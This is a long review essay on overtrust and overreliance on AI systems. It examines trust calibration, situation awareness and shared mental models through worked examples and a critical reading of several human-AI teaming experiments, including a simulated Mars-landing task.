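# Shared mental models and situation awareness as a remedy for overtrust in AI systems

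## Overtrust, mental models and situation awareness: the terms and how they are measured

Overtrust in an AI system is trust that exceeds what the system can do. It matters mainly because people who overtrust a system tend to accept its output when it is wrong. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have proposed reducing overtrust by giving the user and the AI a common understanding of the situation and of the AI's reasoning and limits. The proposal takes two ideas from older research on aircrews, military units and other teams. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is currently happening. A shared mental model is similar knowledge among team members that lets them anticipate one another.

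A simple example of overtrust is a 2023 court brief in which lawyers cited six cases that did not exist. A large language model, a program that generates text, had produced the citations, and the lawyers did not know they were false. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the brief as evidence that even skilled professionals accept wrong output when it sounds plausible, especially if they have little time to check it.

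The brief is good evidence of what the lawyers did, but we can infer little from it about what they thought of the model. They may have thought highly of it, or they may have had mild doubts but gone ahead because they had a deadline.

### Trust and reliance

Much later work on AI uses the definitions from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is a behavior, and Lee and See use a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to explain how trust leads to it. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow, which they often do not. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because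 setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time, reducing workload and exploring what the system can do (Ibrahim et al.).

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capabilities. Lee and See draw it as a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal, and points above the line represent overtrust while those below it represent distrust. Because an overall match can hide mismatches, they add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A lawyer whose trust has high functional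 specificity might let a language model tidy her paragraphs but not supply her citations. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it will fall when she moves to a kind of question that the model handles badly.

Authors use these terms differently. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, distinguish trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, the property of a system that justifies that attitude, and note that people often trust untrustworthy systems. But they also use "overtrust" for the act of relying on an AI that is wrong, which Ibrahim and colleagues call overreliance and treat strictly as behaviour. The older literature on automation uses "misuse" for roughly the same failure and "disuse" for relying too little. The distinction between attitude and behaviour matters because a warning label could lower users' stated trust without reducing the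 number of wrong outputs they accept.

To measure reliance, a researcher needs to know whether each AI output was right and whether the user accepted it. Suppose a language model gives a lawyer 100 citations, of which 80 are real and 20 are fabricated. She accepts 80 of the 100 and strikes out the rest, as follows.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** (80 outputs) | 64 (appropriate reliance) | 16 (underreliance) |
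| **AI wrong** (20 outputs) | 16 (overreliance) | 4 (appropriate rejection) |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, here 16/20, or 80%. The underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that the user rejects, here 16/80, or 20%. If a researcher asked this lawyer how often she expects the model to be right, she might well answer "about 80% of the time", which is correct. Her trust is well calibrated overall, but it is useless for judging individual citations because she accepts four in five whether they are real or not.

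A colleague might also accept 80 of the same 100 citations, but choose 76 real ones and 4 fabricated ones. His overreliance rate is 4/20, or 20%, and his underreliance rate is 4/80, or 5%. He follows the model exactly as often as she does and would give the same answer about his trust, yet his brief contains a quarter as many false citations. He has some way of telling the model's good outputs from its bad ones, which she lacks.

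Neither rate means much alone. A lawyer who strikes out every citation has an overreliance rate of zero and an underreliance rate of 100%, and has gained nothing from the model. The overreliance rate is also calculated only from the wrong outputs. If the model had fabricated 2 citations in 100, the rate would depend on two decisions, and a researcher would need either far more cases or deliberately planted errors. However, planted errors change how reliable the system appears to participants.

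The table also assumes that every output is right or wrong and that every user accepts or rejects it. Lee and See concede that reliance usually comes in degrees. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Advice on whether to leave a job, for example, has no obvious place in the table.

### Situation awareness and mental models

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too much on an automated navigation system, a technology older than today's AI. Lee and See recount that the system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The term "overreliance" is accurate here, but it does not cover what the officers knew and did not know, which human factors researchers describe with the concept of situation awareness.

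The human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the term its standard definition in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses it. Situation awareness has three levels:

1. Perception: noticing the relevant elements of the environment.
2. Comprehension: understanding what those elements mean.
3. Projection: anticipating their status in the near future.

An officer on a ship's bridge reaches the first level when she reads the displayed position and sees a buoy through the window. She reaches the second when she realises that the two do not match and the displayed position must be wrong. She reaches the third when she works out where the ship will be in an hour if nobody changes course. Each level depends on the one before it. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Some researchers,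 however, dispute whether situation awareness is a valid construct.

A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how something works. It is easily confused with situation awareness, because both involve describing, explaining and predicting. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, distinguishes them by duration and function. A mental model is held in long-term memory, and a person can "run" it to produce a prediction. Situation awareness is temporary and arises when a person applies her mental models to her current situation. An officer may know precisely how her navigation system behaves after a fault but not notice that it has one, or she may notice the warning light but not know what it means.

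Mental models are incomplete, and some are false. The psychologist Donald Norman gave the example of people who press the clear key on a pocket calculator many more times than necessary. The extra presses do no harm, so nothing prompts the user to correct the belief behind them. A user whose AI system has been right so far is in a somewhat similar position. She may be quite wrong about what the system can do and see no evidence of her mistake until the system fails.

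Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, extended the idea from individuals to teams. They were interested in how to train teams, and hypothesized that members with similar knowledge of the task and of one another can predict what their colleagues will need and do. For example, a nurse who knows the next step of an operation can have the instrument ready before the surgeon asks. They proposed that each member holds up to four models, covering the equipment, the task, the teammates (their tendencies and beliefs), and the team's interaction (who does what, and who talks to whom). Later authors often reduce these to a task model and a team model.

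This kind of sharing matters most when time is short. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) contrast medical and military teams, whose members must anticipate one another and synchronise their work in a changing environment, with software design or management consulting teams, whose work centres on knowledge and decisions. The evidence from human teams is fairly good. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reports a field study of 71 military combat teams in which the similarity of members' task models and the similarity of their teamwork models each predicted how well the team performed. As of 2022, the same review found no version of the concept that had been quantitatively linked to better performance in teams of humans and AI systems.

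Shared situation awareness is the counterpart of shared mental models for the present moment. The National Academies define it as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the things that their roles require in common. In a joint operation, for example, an air operations officer and an army officer both need to know the weather, the first because it affects flight patterns and the second because it affects troop positions and supply vehicles. If they disagree about where a storm is, their plans will conflict. The National Academies use a separate term, team situation awareness, for the degree to which each member has the awareness that his or her own job requires.

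### What a user might share with an AI

People and AI systems use different sensors and sources of information, and the National Academies expect them to interpret that information through quite different models. "Sharing" therefore has a looser meaning here than it does between two pilots. The term is also vague, because a user and an AI might have at least three different things in common.

One is the picture of the situation, the facts both are working from. For the lawyers, this would include the facts of the lawsuit, the court hearing it, and the documents given to the language model. A user who sees that the AI lacks a document, or has an outdated one, has a reason to doubt its output even without understanding how the AI works.

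Another is the AI's reasoning on this case, which designers can present in several ways. Transparency means displaying, during the task, what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. An explanation is an account of why the system produced an output, and usually comes with the output or after it. According to Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, transparency concerns the present and near future and supports situation awareness, while explanations mainly concern the past and build mental models. Some language models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before their answer. Users may see it in full or in summary. With any of these, it matters whether the stated reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output.

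The remaining candidate is knowledge of when the AI fails. Every imperfect system has an error boundary, which separates the kinds of cases it gets right from the kinds it gets wrong, and a user may know roughly where that boundary is. This knowledge is a mental model of the AI, and the user can apply it to new cases.

A user can have one of these without the others. The lawyers could have agreed with the language model on every fact of the lawsuit, read a fluent account of why each cited case supported their argument, and still filed the brief. If they had known that language models fabricate citations, they could have looked up the cases without any insight into this particular output, but that general knowledge would not have told them which citations were false.

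### Measuring awareness, understanding and trust

Researchers cannot directly observe what a person knows or feels, so they infer it from what she does or reports. Both methods have known faults.

The best-known method for measuring situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter pauses a simulation from time to time and asks the participant about its current and future state, such as how fast the ship is moving, whether its position is reliable, and where it will be in ten minutes. The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, identified 38 measurement tools. It found the most extensive evidence of validity for probing techniques, particularly SAGAT, but also found concerns about usability.

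SAGAT requires pausing the task to ask questions, which cannot be done on a real ship. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in groups of 24 and 29 participants as a possible substitute that does not interrupt the work. With any method based on questions, researchers learn only about what they thought to ask, and a question can direct the participant's attention to something she had been ignoring. A participant might also answer every SAGAT question about the ship correctly and still accept a bad recommendation about its course.

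According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, most authors think researchers should measure the expectations a mental model produces rather than try to reconstruct how the mind represents it. With an AI system, this means showing the user a new case and asking what the system will output, or whether it will be right. These tests measure something close to what a user needs in practice, but a single overall score can mislead. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. A user who knows the subject well could work out the correct answer each time, give it as her prediction of the AI's output, and score 80% while knowing nothing about the AI. She would be wrong only on the 20 cases where the AI errs, which are the ones that matter for overreliance. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring those cases separately.

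Counting agreement is easier but less informative. Both lawyers in the invented example above agreed with the model on 80 of 100 citations, so the count alone would not distinguish them. Agreement also does not show that the AI influenced the user. Unless researchers ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, they cannot tell a user whom the AI misled from one who would have made the same error unaided. Research on human teams has a similar problem, because researchers often measure how far a mental model is shared by the percentage of questions that two teammates answer identically. Nancy Cooke, who did much of the early work on such measures, warned that team members could have similar knowledge and "they could all be wrong". Some authors nonetheless leave accuracy out of the definition of a shared mental model, arguing that it can be checked without comparing teammates. Under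 that definition, the lawyers' agreement with the language model about six nonexistent cases would count towards a shared mental model.

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, because trust is an attitude and people can report their attitudes. But these reports depend on introspection, which is not fully reliable, and asking people how trustworthy an AI is may make them more sceptical of it. Peters and Visser also question experiments in which participants have nothing to lose. Under the definition they adopt, trust involves recognising and accepting a risk, so participants who see no risk may be reporting only confidence.

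Questionnaire scores also do not reliably indicate who will miss an error. Lee and See discuss a study in which participants filled in a scale of complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation, and then monitored an automated system of constant reliability. High scorers detected 53.4% of the system's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

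## How shared understanding is supposed to reduce overtrust

Most researchers who want people and AI systems to share an understanding are trying to make the two work well together, and reducing overtrust is only part of that aim. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming*, written with military command in mind, warns that a person and an AI will do no better together than either would alone unless the person can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time. In these terms, overtrust is a failure of appropriate trust, and the proposed remedy is to help the person understand and predict the AI better.

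### What the proponents claim

Endsley, who chaired the panel behind that report, gives the most detailed account of what a person and an AI should share. Her *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) divides it into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Taskwork awareness covers the world and the equipment, so a ship's officer needs to know the ship's position, the weather and the nearby traffic. Agent awareness covers the AI itself, such as which mode the navigation system is in and whether it can handle current conditions. Teamwork awareness covers coordination, such as whether the officer or the system is steering.

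Overtrust is mainly a problem of agent awareness. In *Comments on AI Framework*, a letter to the US standards agency NIST, Endsley (2022) lists what people need to know about an AI, including the information it has picked up, its interpretation and projections, its confidence, its next actions, and its capabilities and limitations "in the present context". The last item matters most for overtrust because, as with the lawyer's citations, users cannot tell from a system's overall reliability whether to accept a particular output.

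In *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews, Lilly, Srivastava and Feigh start instead from shared mental models, adopting the hypothesis of Cannon-Bowers and colleagues that similar models help team members anticipate one another. The hypothesis concerns coordination and does not mention errors. Some coordination only requires everyone to follow the same convention, as in Andrews and colleagues' example of passing on the right in a hallway. But agreement between a ship's officer and an AI system does not make a recommended course safe, because the course may still run onto rocks.

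Andrews and colleagues also point out that designers fix much of an AI's behaviour in advance. Two people can adjust to each other, but a person working with a fixed system has one correct set of expectations to learn. As a remedy for overtrust, a "shared" mental model therefore mostly means that the user's expectations of the AI are accurate, and similarity between the user's and the AI's models matters less.

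Computer scientists make a version of the claim too. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, treats shared mental models as the psychological goal of explainable AI, which develops methods for making AI decisions understandable. It quotes the US defence research agency DARPA, which wants users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

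Work on shared understanding sometimes aims to build trust without specifying that the trust should be appropriate. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command, calls for accurate and explainable AI so that human teammates can "build trust" in it. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) extend Endsley's model of team awareness by giving the AI its own perception, comprehension and projection. They also aim to build trust, partly because they think many people hesitate to accept AI as a genuine team member and so underuse it. Building trust is sensible where people reject a good system, but it does not help someone who already accepts too much. Lou and colleagues also warn that an AI that caters to its users' expectations can create false confidence.

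### Transparency for this case, explanation for the next

Designers have two main ways to produce shared understanding. According to Endsley, live transparency helps the user understand the current case, and explanations build the mental model that the user will bring to later cases.

She separates them mainly because of time pressure. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she argues that people who must decide in real time cannot examine the factors behind each recommendation, and that a designer who expects them to may overload them. The National Academies agree about fast-moving work but add that explanations can affect a decision directly when the user has time to read them. A lawyer checking citations the day before a deadline has that time, unlike an officer in heavy traffic.

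A user's mental model can also go out of date because AI systems change. A system that continues to learn, or that its developer updates remotely, may fail on different cases this month than last month, and the user may not know it. The National Academies want live transparency partly to compensate for such gaps in users' understanding.

Miller (2021), cited by the National Academies, doubts that live displays can do this, because people in demanding military settings will have no attention to spare for reviewing an AI's performance. On this view, understanding has to come from training and briefings beforehand or a debriefing afterwards. If Miller is right, users have to know the AI's limits before the task starts. The National Academies panel left the question to further research.

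### From the display to the decision

None of these researchers claims that showing people information is enough to stop them accepting bad output. Several things have to happen in between. Suppose an AI system recommends routes to a ship's officer, and its developers trained it mostly on voyages in fair weather. For shared understanding to prevent overreliance during a storm, the following must all occur:

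1. The display shows that the ship is heading into a storm.
2. The officer notices.
3. She understands what the storm means for the AI, which has had little training on such conditions.
4. She predicts that the route now on the screen is probably a bad one.
5. She withholds acceptance and chooses a route some other way.

If each of the five steps succeeded 90% of the time, given that the previous one had, the officer would reject the bad route only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why success at one step is weak evidence of a good outcome. In an experiment, a new display might greatly improve what officers notice and understand, while they still accept almost as many bad routes as before.

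Efforts to build shared understanding can fail at the start because nobody knows what to display. According to *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, even the developers of a learning system often don't know which features of a situation it uses or what its limits are. They might not know, for example, that storms cause it problems.

The officer may not notice the storm even when it is displayed, since people who rely on an automated system tend to look elsewhere. Researchers do not always check whether people have taken in what a display shows. For example, Andrews and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolstad and Endsley (1999) that equated the presence of shared displays with shared task models and did not explicitly try to measure the models. People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Endsley reports that her meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between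 people's actual and perceived awareness. An officer who has missed the storm warning may therefore feel well informed and not look for it.

Understanding and prediction depend on the officer's mental model of the AI. Endsley cites Druce and colleagues (2021), who found that people readily adopt highly inaccurate models of how AI systems work and that these models are very hard to correct. For example, an officer whose system has handled two rough nights well might conclude that it works well in storms.

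A person who correctly suspects that an AI is wrong may still not change their decision. Endsley argues that people anchor on an AI's recommendation and then gather information for or against it, which encourages them to confirm it. An officer who has already seen the recommended route may therefore choose one close to it. To choose differently, she also needs a good alternative, which has so far been assumed.

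### When understanding improves decisions

In the example, suppose 80 of 100 voyages take place in clear weather and 20 in storms. The AI recommends one of several routes each time, and it is right on 90% of the clear-weather voyages and 30% of the stormy ones, or 72 + 6 = 78 voyages in total. An officer who accepts every recommendation will therefore be right 78% of the time.

Another officer accepts the AI's route in clear weather but chooses her own in storms, where she is right 60% of the time. She gets 72 clear-weather voyages and 12 stormy ones right, for a total of 84. Her gain is the share of stormy voyages multiplied by her advantage over the AI on them: 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

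To get this gain, she must see the storm, know that the AI does badly in storms, and have a fallback that is better than the AI. The table shows what happens when one of these is missing. Every row except the last assumes that an officer choosing her own route is right 60% of the time in any weather.

| Officer | Routes accepted | Bad routes accepted | Voyages right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 22 of 22 | 78 |
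| Sees storms, knows the AI's limits, has a better fallback | 80 | 8 of 22 | 84 |
| Cannot see storms, so sets aside 20 routes at random | 80 | 17.6 of 22 | 74.4 |
| Sees storms but does not know the AI fails in them | 100 | 22 of 22 | 78 |
| Sees storms and knows the AI's limits, but is right only 30% of the time in storms | 80 | 8 of 22 | 78 |

If the officer knows the AI's limits but can't see the storm, she does worse by acting on that knowledge than by accepting every route. She knows that one voyage in five is stormy, so she rejects one route in five, but most of the routes she rejects are good.

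Seeing the storm doesn't help an officer who doesn't know that the AI is less reliable in storms. A false belief about the AI's limits would be much worse. An officer who thought the system was good in storms and poor in clear weather, and acted on that belief, would be right on only 6 + 48 = 54 voyages.

The last row shows an officer who understands the situation and the AI perfectly well but is no better in storms than the AI is. She accepts 8 bad routes instead of 22, so her overreliance rate falls from 100% to 36%, and yet the same number of voyages go right. An experiment that measured only overreliance would record a large improvement. Her fallback need not be her own judgement, of course. She might wait for the storm to pass or radio someone who knows the waters. (If there were only two routes, she could also take whichever one the AI did not recommend, and be right on 14 of the 20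 stormy voyages.)

Transparency and explanations can help with only part of this. A live display can help the officer see the storm, and explanations of past errors can help her learn that storms are a problem, but neither makes her a better navigator. Endsley therefore asks for training that preserves people's own skills. She warns that people who lose those skills will be less able to detect an AI's errors and to take over from it. This is a problem for the officer in the example, who lets the AI choose on four voyages in five and then needs her own skill in the worst weather.

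Real users also mistake one kind of case for the other. Suppose the officer recognises only half the storms and takes a tenth of the clear-weather voyages for stormy ones. She gains 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.30, or 3 points, on the storms she recognises, but loses 0.80 × 0.1 × 0.30, or 2.4 points, by overruling good advice in clear weather. Her net gain is 0.6 of a point, compared with 6 when she made no such mistakes. False alarms offset most of her gain because clear weather is four times as common as storms.

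Even the best-informed officer misses some errors. She accepts all eight of the bad routes that the AI recommends in clear weather, because nothing she knows about the AI distinguishes them from the good ones. Shared understanding can remove only the errors that come with some recognisable sign.

The AI could display a warning whenever its recommendation is unreliable, so that the officer would not need to spot the storm or remember what it implies. This would help where the system can detect its own limits, but the National Academies are particularly concerned about cases where it cannot. And if a system could always identify its own bad routes, its designers could have it withhold them.

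### What team studies found about sharing and trust

The experiments on human-AI teams mostly test whether teams with more shared understanding also trust more or perform better. They do not test every step by which shared understanding is supposed to reduce overtrust.

In *The impact of multimodal communication on a shared mental model* (2018), Hanna and Richards studied people working with intelligent virtual agents, software characters that communicate through words and gestures. Andrews and colleagues report that better shared models of the task and of the teamwork were both associated with greater trust in the agent, slightly more strongly for the task. They also report that trust was associated with commitment to the task, and commitment with better team performance.

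These are correlations, and Hanna and Richards measured the quality of the shared models only by asking participants to rate it. A participant who liked the agent might have reported both a good shared understanding and high trust, whether or not she could predict what the agent would do. If sharing did increase trust, that would be welcome if the agent was reliable but harmful if it was not. We cannot tell from a correlation with average trust which participants trusted the agent on the wrong occasions.

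*Let's Think Together!*, by Schelble and colleagues, compared three-member teams that included one or two AI teammates with all-human teams. The teams used NeoCITIES, an emergency response simulation in which they had a set time to allocate scarce resources. Participants trusted AI teammates less and perceived less team cognition, roughly the team's joint knowledge and thinking. The similarity of team members' mental models was inconsistent. Explicitly shared goals and communication about actions particularly benefited the teams with AI members.

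People may trust an AI less than they trust a human colleague and still trust it more than they should, so the lower trust does not rule out overtrust.

Two related experiments give further reasons for caution. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021), also based on a simulated emergency, compared teams with different mixes of people and AI systems and found that perceived team cognition did not predict performance. This weakens conclusions that rely on people's own ratings of how much understanding they share. *I See You* varied how much spatial awareness teams had in NeoCITIES. Teams with AI members tended to have more similar mental models when spatial awareness was high, while all-human teams showed the reverse trend. The simple effects behind this pattern were inconclusive. If the trend in teams with AI members is real, better information about the situation can bring their mental models closer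 together, an early step in the chain.

As of 2022, Andrews and colleagues could find no study that had collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team. They also question a 2020 experiment that Gervits and colleagues presented as the first empirical support for shared mental models in human-agent teams. Participants worked with several robots, but the mental models were shared among the robots, and the researchers did not measure the human's mental model.

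### Why a change in average trust is not enough

Like the two lawyers, the officer who sees storms and the officer who sets aside routes at random accept equally often, but only the first can tell good output from bad. The first accepts 72 of the 78 good routes (92%) and 8 of the 22 bad ones (36%), while the second accepts 80% of each. The difference between an officer's acceptance rates for good and bad routes measures how well that officer tells them apart. It is 56 points for the first officer and zero for the second. To reduce overtrust usefully, shared understanding has to increase this difference.

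A remedy that only makes people more wary will not help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose a ship's officer accepts all 100 routes an AI system recommends, 22 of which are bad. If a warning label led her to reject a fifth of them at random, she would accept about 18 bad routes instead of 22, but she would also reject about 16 good ones, and her voyages would turn out worse.

Explanations can also increase trust without justifying it. The National Academies panel uses a distinction from Lee and See to describe three ways an explanation can affect trust. It may make the user feel safe or at ease. It may use the right vocabulary, so that a system that talks "like a pilot" receives some of the trust people give to pilots. Or it may reveal the reasoning behind the output, though this takes time and the user may not be able to follow it. Only the third gives the user grounds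 for accepting one output and rejecting another. The panel cites studies in which explanations encouraged trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even though they contained no meaningful new information.

This can be hard to see in performance figures. Suppose the officer who rejects routes at random starts to receive fluent explanations, finds them all convincing, and accepts every route. Her success rate rises from 74.4% to 78%, because the AI is right more often than she is. But she now accepts all 22 bad routes instead of about 18. A researcher who looked only at her success rate and her trust would see both rise, although the officer knows no more about storms than before.

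## Giving the user the same picture of the situation as the AI

The simplest thing to share with a user is the facts of the case. The ship's officer in the storm example had to know about the weather before she could doubt a route because of it. Many recommender systems do not show users such facts. They gather and interpret the data and propose an action, which the user approves or vetoes without having seen any of the data.

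Two experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology are the most direct test of whether giving users the facts reduces overreliance. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh reported the first in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (2022). Their second paper, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), covers both. All three had also worked on the 2022 review of shared mental models in human-AI teams.

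Srivastava and colleagues started from research on how people make decisions in demanding real situations, which suggests that deciding is often easy for someone who has spent enough time assessing the situation. A user who sees only a recommendation skips that assessment. An explanation doesn't fully make up for this, because the user has to work backwards from an answer she already has. The researchers therefore wanted to show people the inputs before the output. This also avoids having to explain an algorithm that may be too complex.

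### The Mars landing task

Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars, who had to decide whether to land a probe or abort. An "AI Mission Computer" advised them. It was really a script, with answers that the researchers had fixed in advance. In its full version, a trial went as follows:

1. The participant looks at three screens of world information, showing the positions of GPS satellites, the locations of dust storms, and the angle at which the craft would enter the atmosphere.
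2. She judges whether conditions are risky or safe, and then sees the computer's verdict on the same question.
3. She sees six charts describing a proposed trajectory, such as heat load over time, with shading to mark safe, risky and dangerous values.
4. She decides whether to land or abort.
5. The computer reveals its own recommendation.
6. She makes the final decision.

A third of the participants skipped the first two steps and began with the charts. Another third viewed the world information, and the rest viewed it and also answered a question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Half of each third also had to mark every trajectory chart "good", "bad" or "maybe". This made six groups of 15, or 90 people in each experiment, all recruited online. Each person completed ten trials with no time limit.

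The participants were novices, but they had to pass a test to continue. According to conference slides on the first experiment by Srivastava and Feigh (2022), passing meant answering five of six questions about the world information correctly in their last three practice rounds and making the right decision in two of those rounds.

Every participant, including those who saw no world information, committed to an answer before seeing the computer's recommendation. The researchers used the share of trials on which the answer matched the recommendation as a "crude measure" of shared situation awareness.

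### When the AI was always right

In the first experiment, the computer's recommendation was correct on every trial. Before seeing it, participants without world information gave the same answer as the computer 60–85% of the time, and those with the information did so 80–95% of the time. Since the computer was always right, the information made people better at the task. After they saw the recommendation, final agreement was about 90% whether or not they had the information.

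The 2022 paper also concludes that world information reduced overreliance. Srivastava and colleagues base this on the finding that participants without the information changed their answer to match the computer's significantly more often. But the computer never gave wrong advice in this experiment, so every participant who switched to its answer was correcting a mistake.

Participants without world information also had more mistakes to correct. If we take the midpoints of the two ranges, they started at about 72% agreement and rose to 90%, while those with it started at about 87% and had little room to rise. The two groups would therefore differ somewhat in switching even if they were equally willing to defer. Participants who had the information but held out against the computer were wrong each time, which is underreliance.

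People who switch readily to good advice might well do the same with bad advice, but the first experiment could not test this. The 2022 paper acknowledges that agreement can't be separated from performance when the AI is perfect, and the 2023 paper accepts that agreeing with such an AI may be "positive behavior".

### When the AI was wrong on four trials in ten

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited another 90 people and made the computer's recommendation correct only 60% of the time. The computer failed under a specific weather condition, which they did not reveal to participants. They chose 60% because earlier research had estimated that unreliable automation starts to affect people's performance when its reliability falls to about 70%.

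The table compares the results. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the information had no effect.

| Outcome | AI always right | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement with the AI | 60–85% without world information, 80–95% with it (p = 0.0001) | 60–75% without, 55–70% with (p = 0.21) |
| Final agreement, all trials | About 90% in every group (p = 0.93) | No significant effect (p = 0.08) |
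| Final agreement when the AI was wrong | No such trials | Fell towards 40% with more information (F(2,82) = 8.115, p = 0.0006) |
| Rated trust in the AI's capabilities | No effect | No significant effect (p = 0.48) |

The result for wrong advice matters most, and although it is one of several tests, its p-value is small enough to survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Final agreement with correct advice rose towards 100% as participants had more information, though the paper reports no separate test of this. Together these trends suggest that participants became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, rather than just more suspicious.

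The weak result for final agreement across all trials is therefore less disappointing than it looks. Suppose the information raised acceptance of right advice from 90% to 95% and cut acceptance of wrong advice from 65% to 40%. (Apart from the 40%, these figures are invented.) The gap between the two rates would more than double, from 25 to 55 points, but overall agreement would fall only from 80% to 73%.

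Initial agreement is a poor measure for the same reason. Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% agreement as ideal, since the computer was right 60% of the time. But a participant who agreed with four of the six right recommendations and two of the four wrong ones would also score 60%, despite making four mistakes in ten trials.

In their initial answers, given before they saw the computer's recommendation, participants without world information agreed with it on 60–75% of trials. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the computer's, they would have agreed on at most 60%, on average. This suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes as the computer, presumably because the trajectory charts looked acceptable and they had no information about the weather. If so, some of their final agreement with wrong advice was not deference. The researchers could have used the initial answers to separate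 the people whom the computer misled from those who were already wrong, but their analysis of the wrong-advice trials uses only the final answer.

Participants with the most information still relied too much on the AI. They ended up agreeing with about two in five of its wrong recommendations, even though they had seen the weather, had committed to their own answer first, and faced errors the researchers had designed for novices to detect.

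According to the paper's abstract, the technique "accurately calibrated" participants' trust, but the trust ratings don't support this. When the computer was unreliable, trust fell slightly with more information, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. Ten trials may be too few to change a general attitude. Participants may also have learned to distrust the computer in bad weather without changing their overall rating of it, and a questionnaire about its general capabilities would miss that. In any case, the experiment is evidence about overreliance and gives little support to any claim about overtrust.

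In both experiments, participants who received the information reported more effort, and in the second they clearly reported more mental demand as well. With the perfect computer, they also found the task less frustrating and rated their own performance higher, but neither benefit was significant with the unreliable one. The added workload might matter more outside the experiment, where a commander could be short of time.

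### Shared awareness or better judgement?

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the improvement to shared situation awareness. A simpler explanation is that participants who could see the weather knew when not to land.

The information included the cue on which the computer failed. A participant who saw a severe dust storm could decide to abort and stick to her decision whatever the computer recommended, without knowing that it was unreliable in storms or having any view about how it worked. In the first experiment, the same kind of information improved people's judgement even when the computer made no errors.

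The information also didn't show how the computer reached a recommendation, only some of what it was supposed to be using. The researchers count this omission as an advantage, because the method would work with any system. But the omission also makes it harder to attribute the result to an understanding of the AI.

They concede that they could not verify that shared awareness rose, since they had no comparable measure for participants who saw no world information. They argue instead that because human teams that perform well have shared mental models, and these participants performed better, their shared awareness must have increased. This doesn't follow, because performance can improve for other reasons, such as simply being able to see a dust storm.

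The groups also differed in that only participants with world information saw the computer's assessment of whether conditions were risky, which was always correct, even in the second experiment. The paper describes the computer's errors as "all risky", presumably meaning it recommended landings it should have advised against. If so, some participants saw the computer call the conditions risky and then recommend landing anyway. That contradiction is a good reason to reject the advice, and users of a real system might not see one.

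These explanations would not be hard to test against each other. One group could see the world information and decide without an AI, which would show how much of the benefit came from better judgement. Other participants could predict, before each recommendation, whether the computer would be right. If they had learned its error boundary, their predictions should improve over the trials, even for conditions in which they were unsure of the right decision themselves.

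The explanation matters mainly for predicting where the method will work. If the benefit comes from better judgement, it will appear only when users can interpret the facts and the facts give some sign of the AI's mistakes. Users who can interpret the facts that well may also not need the AI. If participants in the second experiment had accepted all of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones, they would have been right on 84% of trials. That is much better than the computer's 60%, but no better than the 80–95% that informed participants in the first experiment achieved before they saw its recommendation. The comparison is rough, since these were different people and the computer had already told them whether conditions were risky, but it suggests that the recommendation may have added little.

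Making people engage with the charts had no significant effect in either experiment. Marking six charts "good", "bad" or "maybe" takes some thought, but the charts did not include information about the weather. In the convoy experiments described in the next section, giving participants more information about the task also led them to reject more advice.

### Information with and without a recommendation

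An experiment at the University of Western Australia comes closer to distinguishing whether people judge better for themselves or make better use of advice. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave people the same extra information with and without a recommendation. The 142 students had to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission, comparing them on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. The weights of these factors differed between missions, and conditions such as traffic could change the vehicles' scores.

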